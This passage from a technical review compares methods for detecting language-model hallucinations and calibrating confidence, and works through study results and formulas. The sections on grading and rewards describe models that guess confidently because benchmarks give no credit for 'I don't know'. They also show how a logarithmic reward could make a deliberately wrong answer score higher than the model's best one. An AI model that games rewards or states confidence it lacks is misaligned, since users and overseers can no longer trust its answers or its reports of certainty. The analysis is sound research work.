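|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

BSDetector did best on all four datasets, but on GSM8K nearly all of its gain over the verdict alone came from the step-by-step samples. The original answers there were generated without the step-by-step instruction, and only 47% were right. The new samples were probably more accurate, so disagreement with them was good evidence that the original answer was wrong. The gain would probably be smaller for a model that already reasons before answering.

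The choice of similarity measure mattered too. Replacing BSDetector's measure with simple word overlap raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but lowered it from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA.

### Fitting the weights

Chen and Mueller fixed the weights in advance. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, instead let the user combine any set of scores and fit the weights to a particular task. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence:

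- Six scores compare the original answer with $m$ new ones. They include the share of exact matches, the NLI model's average probability of no contradiction, and three measures of text similarity. The sixth is semantic entropy, converted to $1 - \mathrm{SE}/\ln(m+1)$. For ten answers in groups of seven, two and one, this is $1 - 0.80/2.30 = 0.65$.
- Two scores use token probabilities. One is the geometric mean and the other is the probability of the least likely token.
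- Two scores come from a judge model, either the one that wrote the answer or a different one. As in BSDetector, the verdict counts as 1, 0.5 or 0.

The combined score is a weighted average of the chosen scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

For example, suppose semantic entropy gives 0.65, the least likely token 0.10 and the judge 1, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined score is 0.39 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.52.

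To fit the weights, the user needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The software searches for the weights with the highest AUROC on this set, then for the cut-off with the best F1. It can also search for both together.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested this on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 new answers per question. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the combined score ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six. On SVAMP, the better of the two judges reached an AUROC of only 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. However, the judge's instructions allowed a verdict but no explanation, so this result is weak evidence about methods such as ChainPoll that have the judge reason first.

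The best individual score varied by dataset. The probability of the least likely token was among the strongest signals on NQ-Open but among the weakest on GSM8K, where answers are numbers. An operator who fits the weights on trivia questions may therefore overweight a score that works poorly on maths.

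## What does each method assume about the model's calibration?

An operator can use a detector's scores to rank answers, for example by sending the day's 100 most suspicious ones to a human reviewer. This works if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. An operator who instead withholds every answer above a fixed cut-off also needs the same score to correspond to about the same risk of error next month as it did when they chose the cut-off.

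Confidence scores don't need to be calibrated if the operator has labelled answers to choose the cut-off for withholding an answer. Calibration matters when the operator instead calculates the cut-off from how good a right answer is and how bad a wrong one is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a withheld one scores 0. Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p > 4(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.8$. If the confidence scores are calibrated, the operator can set the cut-off at 0.8 without labelling any answers.

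### The weakest assumption behind each method

P(True) ranks answers well if the model usually gives "True" a higher probability for right answers than for wrong ones. A fixed cut-off will still work even if these probabilities are far too high, as long as the prompt and the kind of question stay the same. The model has to be calibrated only if someone reads a P(True) of 0.97 as a 97% chance that the answer is right.

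ChainPoll needs a judge that says "yes" (hallucinated) more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Its score estimates how often the judge would say "yes", which is not the chance that the answer is wrong. Take a judge that says "yes" to wrong answers with probability 0.7 and to right ones with probability 0.3, and suppose three of its five independent votes are "yes". If a share $\pi$ of all answers is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

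$$P(\text{wrong} \mid 3\text{ of }5) = \frac{0.7^3\,0.3^2\,\pi}{0.7^3\,0.3^2\,\pi + 0.3^3\,0.7^2\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.6 means a 70% chance of an error if half of all answers are wrong, but only 21% if one in ten is wrong. With the lower error rate, a much smaller share of the alarms from a fixed cut-off would be correct.

P(IK) assumes that test questions resemble the ones its classifier was trained on. A loose resemblance can be enough for ranking. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier ranked arithmetic questions well after training only on trivia, although its probabilities were miscalibrated. P(IK) also assumes that the model hasn't changed since the classifier was trained, because further training can change which questions the model can answer.

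Semantic entropy ranks questions well if the sampled answers vary more in meaning when the model is wrong than when it is right. It doesn't require the model to judge whether an answer is correct. A cut-off also depends on the sampling settings. The highest possible entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats with ten samples but $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ with five, so a cut-off of 1.7 chosen with ten samples would never trigger an alarm with five.

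Treating the share of samples that agree as a probability requires a much stronger assumption, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls sampling faithfulness. The model must produce each answer at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. P(True) and stated confidence avoid this assumption, but they assume that the model can assess its own answer accurately and express the result as a calibrated number.

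| Method | Ranking works if | A fixed cut-off also needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "True" is usually more probable for right answers | the same judging prompt and similar questions; calibration if the value serves as a probability | a model that affirms whatever it is shown |
| ChainPoll | the judge says "yes" more often to wrong answers | a similar share of wrong answers, to keep the same share of justified alarms | a judge that makes the same mistake as the answer |
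| P(IK) | questions the model can answer usually get higher predictions | questions like those in training, and an unchanged model | a new kind of question |
| Stated confidence | right answers usually get higher numbers | enough different values to place a cut-off between them | nearly every answer gets 90% to 100% |
| Semantic entropy | answers vary more where the model is wrong | the same temperature and number of samples | the same error in every sample |
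| Token probabilities | wrong answers contain less likely tokens | answers of similar length and style | unusual wording |

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Pretraining encourages calibration in base models. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all of a model's probabilities above some threshold by the same factor, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one. If the model is over- or underconfident above the threshold, some factor lowers the loss, so training should already have removed the error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people prefer, which doesn't require accurate probabilities.

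In a brief 2022 experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested an assistant they had trained with RLHF, and its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. They suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on all three evaluations they tried.

For a true-or-false verdict with probability $p$, temperature $T$ changes the value to

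$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

The calculation is easier with odds, because the formula raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A P(True) of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. With $T = 2.5$, the odds become $99^{0.4} \approx 6.3$, and the probability is 6.3 / 7.3 ≈ 0.86. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 is unchanged.

This correction does not change the AUROC. A higher $p$ always gives a higher $p_T$, so the ranking of right and wrong answers stays the same.

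With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by the probability of the chosen option. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 0.60 on one question, with 0.40 on the only other option, and 0.65 on another question, with the rest split equally among three other options. At a temperature of 2.5, the chosen options' probabilities become 0.54 and 0.40, so the order reverses. Sampling new answers at another temperature differs from rescaling these probabilities because it changes which answers appear, and therefore the semantic entropy.

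OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, but it was less so after reinforcement learning. Still, GPT-4 was well calibrated on some tests. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that options to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

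Later work narrowed down which kind of post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses where one is marked as better. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the explanation from the loss, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO had the worst calibration of the four training methods it compared.

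The Mistral comparison concerns probabilities over the meanings of answers, so it is relevant to sampling methods as well as P(True). Base models were well calibrated in this sense even with a billion parameters or fewer. After DPO, an operator can no longer assume that an answer that 80% of samples agree on is right about 80% of the time.

Matta and colleagues show why calibration error alone can mislead. They measured agreement among samples for Llama-3.1-70B and for Nemotron, a version of it with additional RLHF. Nemotron's calibration error was slightly lower (0.325 against 0.365), but so was its AUROC (0.498 against 0.591). Recalibration could not fix this, because Nemotron's agreement scores did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The test used only 200 questions per task, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

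### Reasoning models

Matta and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They used 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA collection. Sample agreement is the share of 16 sampled answers that mean the same as the one under test. The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more than in the ordinary ECE.

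| | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Sample agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 |

P(True) and stated confidence were close to certainty for nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were poorly calibrated and also did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, so raising the temperature would make the numbers less extreme without making either method much more useful. This result comes from one model tested on obscure facts, which it probably often got wrong, and P(True) might do better on easier questions.

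The P(True) values were also inconsistent with each other. Only one answer to a SimpleQA question can be right, so the values for a question's different answers should sum to one. On average, the total differed from one by 4.1. Totals can't be negative, so many must have been far above one, and the model must often have accepted several incompatible answers to the same question.

Sample agreement sums to one by construction, but it was inconsistent in other ways. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the second step alone, with the director's name supplied. The second step should be at least as easy as the full question, but agreement was lower on it in 31% of cases. Agreement also changed by 0.163 on average when the researchers reworded a question. A question with 75% agreement could therefore fall on either side of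 a 70% cut-off depending on how the user phrases it.

The evidence on whether reasoning harms calibration is mixed. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a model is calibrated over meanings when it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Chain-of-thought reasoning can disrupt this calibration because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. Yet when Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of a small post-trained Llama model, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212. Post-training may already have removed most of that model's calibration, leaving little for reasoning to harm.

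Stated confidence is still too high in more recent commercial models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that stated confidence persistently overestimated success in models of all sizes. Estimates of success derived from ratings of effort were less inflated.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace overconfident answers to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. They compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that always guesses scores higher, so a developer who chooses by test results will pick it.

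Kalai and colleagues then checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model grade responses on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. They therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks continue to reward guesses.

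Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering with a probability $p$ of being right is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain 0.5. Testing the same model at several targets shows whether it declines at the right times, even if it never states a probability.

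The argument holds even if post-trained models are no worse than base models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, and Kalai and colleagues extend this result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model can therefore hallucinate. When it doesn't know a birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, and a sampling method can detect that spread.

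*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and says that the problem gets worse when another language model marks the answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) builds on the same argument. It reports both how often a model abstains and how often its remaining answers are wrong, so abstaining does not automatically count as failure.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why models answer when unsure, but it does not by itself explain why their confidence is too high. A student who answers every exam question can still mark which answers are guesses without losing points, and a model that answers every question can still have a calibrated P(True). Kalai and colleagues also prove only which strategy is best on such a test. They report no experiment in which a change in grading made a model hallucinate less.

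### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran an experiment of this kind, although they changed the reward in training rather than the benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, RLCR, the model also writes a confidence $q$ after its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one,

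$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$ on average. The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than the model's best answer. If the best answer has a 30% chance of being right, it scores −0.31 on average, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. The model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the 30% answer scores 0.09 on average, and a deliberate mistake never scores higher than the model's best answer.

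Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested the model on six other datasets, including trivia, science and maths. The classifier in the table is a second model that they trained on labelled answers to predict whether the first model's answer was right.

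| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| The same, with answer token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
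| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This supports the reply to Kalai and colleagues that a model can do well on a right-or-wrong test and still give calibrated confidence. The incentive they describe remains, because an operator who used the confidence to withhold answers would still lose points on such a test.

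Token probabilities were the best score for ranking answers on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, even though their ECE of 0.36 was among the worst in the table. With ordinary reinforcement learning, calibration error fell on HotpotQA as accuracy rose, but it increased on the other datasets.

Most of RLCR's gain came from the reward rather than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to first write an analysis of its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

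"Beyond Binary Rewards" had the RLCR model write several separate analyses of the same answer, each with its own confidence score. The scores usually differed little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. ChainPoll's votes are yes-or-no verdicts and may vary more, but if they behave in the same way, five votes will often provide little more information than one.

### Recalibration and its limits

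An operator who can't retrain a model can adjust its scores instead, usually by temperature scaling. The operator takes a set of answers marked right or wrong, finds the temperature $T$ that minimizes the logarithmic loss of the adjusted probabilities on that set, and applies the same $T$ to every new score.

A single temperature can make scores less extreme, but it can't move them across 0.5. Suppose a model affirms almost everything and only 30% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.90 are right. The highest temperature would bring 0.90 down to just above 0.50. A correction with a shift $b$ as well as a scale $a$ can go further:

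$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With $a = 1$, a shift of about −3.04 turns 0.90 into 0.30. As long as $a$ is positive, the ranking stays the same.

Correcting a model's calibration may not require labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to correct that of a post-trained one. Using Gemma-3-12B, it reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the error on MedMCQA fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

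All these corrections depend on the questions staying similar. Suppose an operator has calibrated a score on questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, and users then start asking harder ones that it gets right only 40% of the time. Even if the scores for right answers and for wrong answers are each distributed as before, an answer that scores 0.86 now has a 64% chance of being right, rather than 86%. Answers with higher scores are still more likely to be right, so a small set of new labels would be enough to correct the scale.

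A model can also be well calibrated on a whole test but miscalibrated on its parts, because the errors cancel out. If a test is half trivia and half law, and a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 but gets 95% of the trivia and 65% of the law questions right, it is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole. A law firm using it would still find it overconfident by 15 percentage points.

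A change of subject can damage the ranking as well, and relabelling the old scores won't fix that. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the classifier's ECE rose from 0.07 on HotpotQA, where it had learned from labelled answers, to 0.24 on the other datasets, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. RLCR's AUROC was almost unchanged on the new datasets, at 0.68, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

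This difficulty was present before chatbots, in earlier language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested both models on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error further on data like that used in training, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar data. Label smoothing trains a model towards targets slightly below 100%, which makes it less certain in general.

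## Which errors does a model fail to notice in its own answers?

Recalibration can't help when wrong answers get the same scores as right ones. This can happen when a mistake in the model's knowledge affects both its answer and its judgement of that answer. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, note that a wrong answer can have a high probability, come with a confident self-assessment and recur across samples.

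Suppose a model has learned that a treaty dates from 1843, when the right year is 1834. It answers "1843" every time, so semantic entropy is zero. When the same model serves as the ChainPoll judge, it usually recalls the same wrong year and flags the answer in only 10% of runs. The probability that five independent votes all pass the answer is

$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.59$$

If the judge misses an error in every run, the wrong answer gets a ChainPoll score of 0, as most right answers do. For example, if the judge has a 5% chance of flagging a right answer in each of five independent runs, about 77% of right answers score 0.

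Miao and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers in five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.45 on maths and 0.46 on reasoning, so wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, it was 0.30. Token entropy did better, averaging 0.65 on maths and 0.57 on reasoning, so the token probabilities contained some information about errors that the stated confidence did not reflect.

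### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They asked each question six times and kept only those that the model answered correctly every time. Then they changed the text around the question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a weak student called Bob only needs to pass a test.

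When the new text led to a wrong answer, the team measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Post-training made Mistral more confident in some of its wrong answers. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

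*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more ordinary prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral. On questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, these prompts produced a wrong answer in 4% to 11% of cases. Even an instruction to be truthful led Llama-3.1-8B to change its correct answer for Greenland's national animal, the polar bear, to the Arctic fox.

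With ordinary prompts, between 9% and 43% of errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Multiplying the lowest rates together, and then the highest, suggests that a model makes a high-certainty error on roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions it can answer.

*HACK* tested whether the models had the right knowledge by shifting their internal states towards those typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had never got right.

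The team also compared ways of catching the highly certain errors. Prompting methods, which included asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. Uncertainty measures did somewhat better, and classifiers trained on internal states did best. Uncertainty measures did poorly partly because the team had selected the errors for their high certainty. The failure of self-reflection is more informative, and suggests that P(True) and ChainPoll may also miss such errors when a model judges its own answers.

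### Errors that survive rewording

Both studies leave out errors like the treaty date, where the model has learned something false. Kim and colleagues included such errors. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated each question using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings.

They call an error a "confabulation" if none of these changes produces the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, so "persistent error" is clearer here. With ten paraphrases, 36% of the errors were persistent, at least one variation corrected 62%, and the model expressed uncertainty about the remaining 2%. More paraphrases might have corrected more errors, so 36% is an upper limit for this set of questions.

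Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones, so persistence alone did not make errors harder to detect. One likely reason is that a persistent error can be a different wrong answer each time, so repeated samples can still disagree.

Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. For most of the persistent errors, the model expressed uncertainty in at least one variation. Only 4% of all errors remained persistent and confident, and the detectors missed half of these. The share missed varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so a particular detector may miss far more or far less than half.

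The detectors gave their highest average scores to questions on which the model expressed uncertainty, so counting "I don't know" as a hallucination would overstate their performance. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used internal states were the best at finding persistent errors, and those that used uncertainty expressed in words were the worst.

### False premises and invented people

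A question that contains a false assumption can lead to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues give an example from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A language model may make the same kind of mistake when it answers such a question, and again when it judges its own answer.

In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested this by asking for biographies of 77 invented people. They made some names by recombining real ones, such as "Donald Robinette Biden Jr.", and others by changing a few letters, as in "Albert Einstan". A few came from games and cartoons. Four open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, wrote five answers to each request.

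When a model received the same name repeatedly, it tended to hallucinate either every time or not at all. Entropy scores detected the hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.75, depending on the model. Scores calculated for separate facts did better, at 0.65 to 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 0.74 to 0.90, but the improvement depends partly on Wikidata, a public database that the method searches for the person. If the search finds nobody, the method reverses the usual score, so that a biography with high token probabilities counts as more suspicious.

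While preparing the dataset, the team also ran a check that resembles ChainPoll. They had Yi-Lightning invent 100 names, then asked it several times whether each was a real person. The majority verdict was right for 76% of the names with one vote, 78% with five and 77% with seven. Written reasoning seemed to matter more than the number of votes. With three votes, accuracy was 77% with reasoning and 65% without it.

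These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The published recall and F1 scores imply that 77 of the 100 names were invented, so a judge that called every name invented would have been right 77% of the time. With one vote, Yi-Lightning recognised 70 of the 77 invented names but only 6 of the 23 real ones. Without reasoning, it recognised 55 invented names and 10 real ones, so reasoning mainly made it more likely to call a name invented.

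### Does a judge favour its own text?

A judge might also rate its own text too highly because the style is familiar. Developers often use a separate judge to avoid this, but there is little evidence that this bias affects factual judgements.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice tests. The model supplying the key, called the judge, overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as right when it had chosen the same wrong options. The paper links this to concerns about self-preference, but writing style could not have influenced the marking, which compared only the chosen options.

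Earlier experiments also suggest that a model's ability to spot errors in an answer depends less on whether it wrote the answer than on whether it shares the writer's knowledge. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, the difficulty depended on which model had written the answer, and the judges showed no sign of a special handicap with their own text. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted Llama-2 7B's errors better than Llama-2 7B did, but this may be because Mistral was the stronger model.

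A better test of self-preference would give a judge the same factual claims in its own wording and in another model's. Any difference in its verdicts would then come from the wording.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

For closed-domain hallucinations, the judge doesn't have to remember the fact. If the prompt contains the treaty's text, which gives the date as 1834, the judge can compare it with the answer "1843" and find the mistake, even if the model learned the wrong date in training. Zhang and colleagues say such errors are easy to identify by comparing the output with the input, but they don't test this.

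In Friel and Sanyal's results, ChainPoll's average AUROC was similar on the two closed-domain datasets (0.79) and the two open-domain ones (0.77). The datasets differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence either way. A judge can still misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the answer. It may also rely on its memory instead of the document, such as by accepting "Paris" as the location of the 2024 Games when the location given in the document is Mars.

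Variation among answers is a poor guide to whether a document supports them. If all ten samples say "Paris" in the Mars example, semantic entropy is zero, but the document supports none of them. Entropy can also be high when every answer is supported. For example, if a document lists four risk factors for a disease and the user asks for one, the samples may name different factors from the list.

### Checking answers with a different model

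The usual remedy for shared mistakes is to use another model. If two of the five votes on the treaty date come from a second model, which flags the wrong date 70% of the time, the probability that all five pass the wrong date falls from 59% to $0.9^3 \times 0.3^2$, or about 7%.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes Finch-Zk, a system from Amazon Web Services that compares answers from several models. The software rewords the user's prompt in several ways and sends the versions to different models. It then splits the original response into sentences, and a judge model compares each sentence with each new answer. Agreement counts as 0, a contradiction as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the sentence's score is a weighted average of these values. If any sentence's score passes the cut-off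 for a contradiction, the software marks the whole response as non-factual.

Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk on FELM, a collection of 847 questions and responses in which human annotators had marked the errors.

| F1 on FELM | Sentences | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 35.4% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4 as judge, with written reasoning | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 46.8% | 62.0% |
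| Finch-Zk, samples from one model | 48.5% | 62.0% |
| Finch-Zk, samples from several models | 49.2% | 65.1% |
| The same, with Llama 4 Scout as judge | 53.3% | 76.3% |

The paper reports improvements of 6% to 39%, but these are relative gains, and the largest is over GPT-4 results from 2023. Compared with SelfCheckGPT, Finch-Zk gained about two percentage points on sentences and three on whole responses.

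Using several models instead of one also added three points on whole responses. This gain is not much larger than the variation from changing the number of samples, which moved F1 between 64.5% and 66.7% with no clear trend. Replacing the judge with Llama 4 Scout added 11 points, so the choice of judge mattered much more than the variety of samples.

However, this test does not compare self-checking with checking by another model, because even the one-model version compared the responses with answers from a different model. FELM dates from 2023, and that version took its samples from Claude 4 Sonnet, which was released in 2025.

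In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues used Finch-Zk to correct Claude 4 Sonnet's answers to 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8% with samples from several models, but stayed at 71.7% without the other models. The gain was only eight questions, and it disappeared when the team used five samples from several models instead of ten.

Detection with ten samples cost about 36 times as much as writing the original answer, compared with 29 times for SelfCheckGPT. Using three samples and judging all sentences in a single request reduced this to about eight times.

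### Why different models make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may reinforce biases they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

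Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Similar training data could explain this, but so could some wrong options being more plausible than others. Accurate models would also agree with each other where the answer key is wrong.

Suppose one model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, a second is wrong on 20, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 15, a detector that flags disagreement between the models misses nine of the first model's 40 errors. If they agreed only at random, it would miss five. Comparing the two models still exposes most of the first model's errors, because the second is often right where the first is wrong.

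*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring identical wrong answers as a share of the cases in which at least one model is wrong. In the example, that is nine out of 45, or 20% rather than 60%.

Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so this correlation may overstate how often models share false beliefs about settled facts.

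*HACK* found much less overlap in errors on questions that both models could answer. The overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means that both models made errors on exactly the same questions, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 for a single model given different kinds of prompt. A second model should therefore be good at catching slips on facts that both models know, but less useful against falsehoods that both have learned. If there is an even chance that the second model has learned the same wrong treaty date, in which case it also flags the date only 10% of the time, the probability that all five votes pass the date is 33%, rather than 7%.

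## What makes a comparison between these methods fair?

To measure a detector's AUROC, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong. Few teams can check thousands of answers by hand, so most use software to compare each answer with a reference answer. The software's mistakes can change which detector scores best.

### Marking by word overlap

The simplest software counts the words an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. The score is usually the F1 of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Answers that score below a chosen cut-off count as wrong.

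If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word. It covers all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer, so the F1 is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong date "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998", so it counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* marked the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal states.

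| | ROUGE-L labels | Judge-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. The paper reports a 45.9% decline for perplexity, but it calculates this by dividing the drop by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-based score, the decline is 31%.

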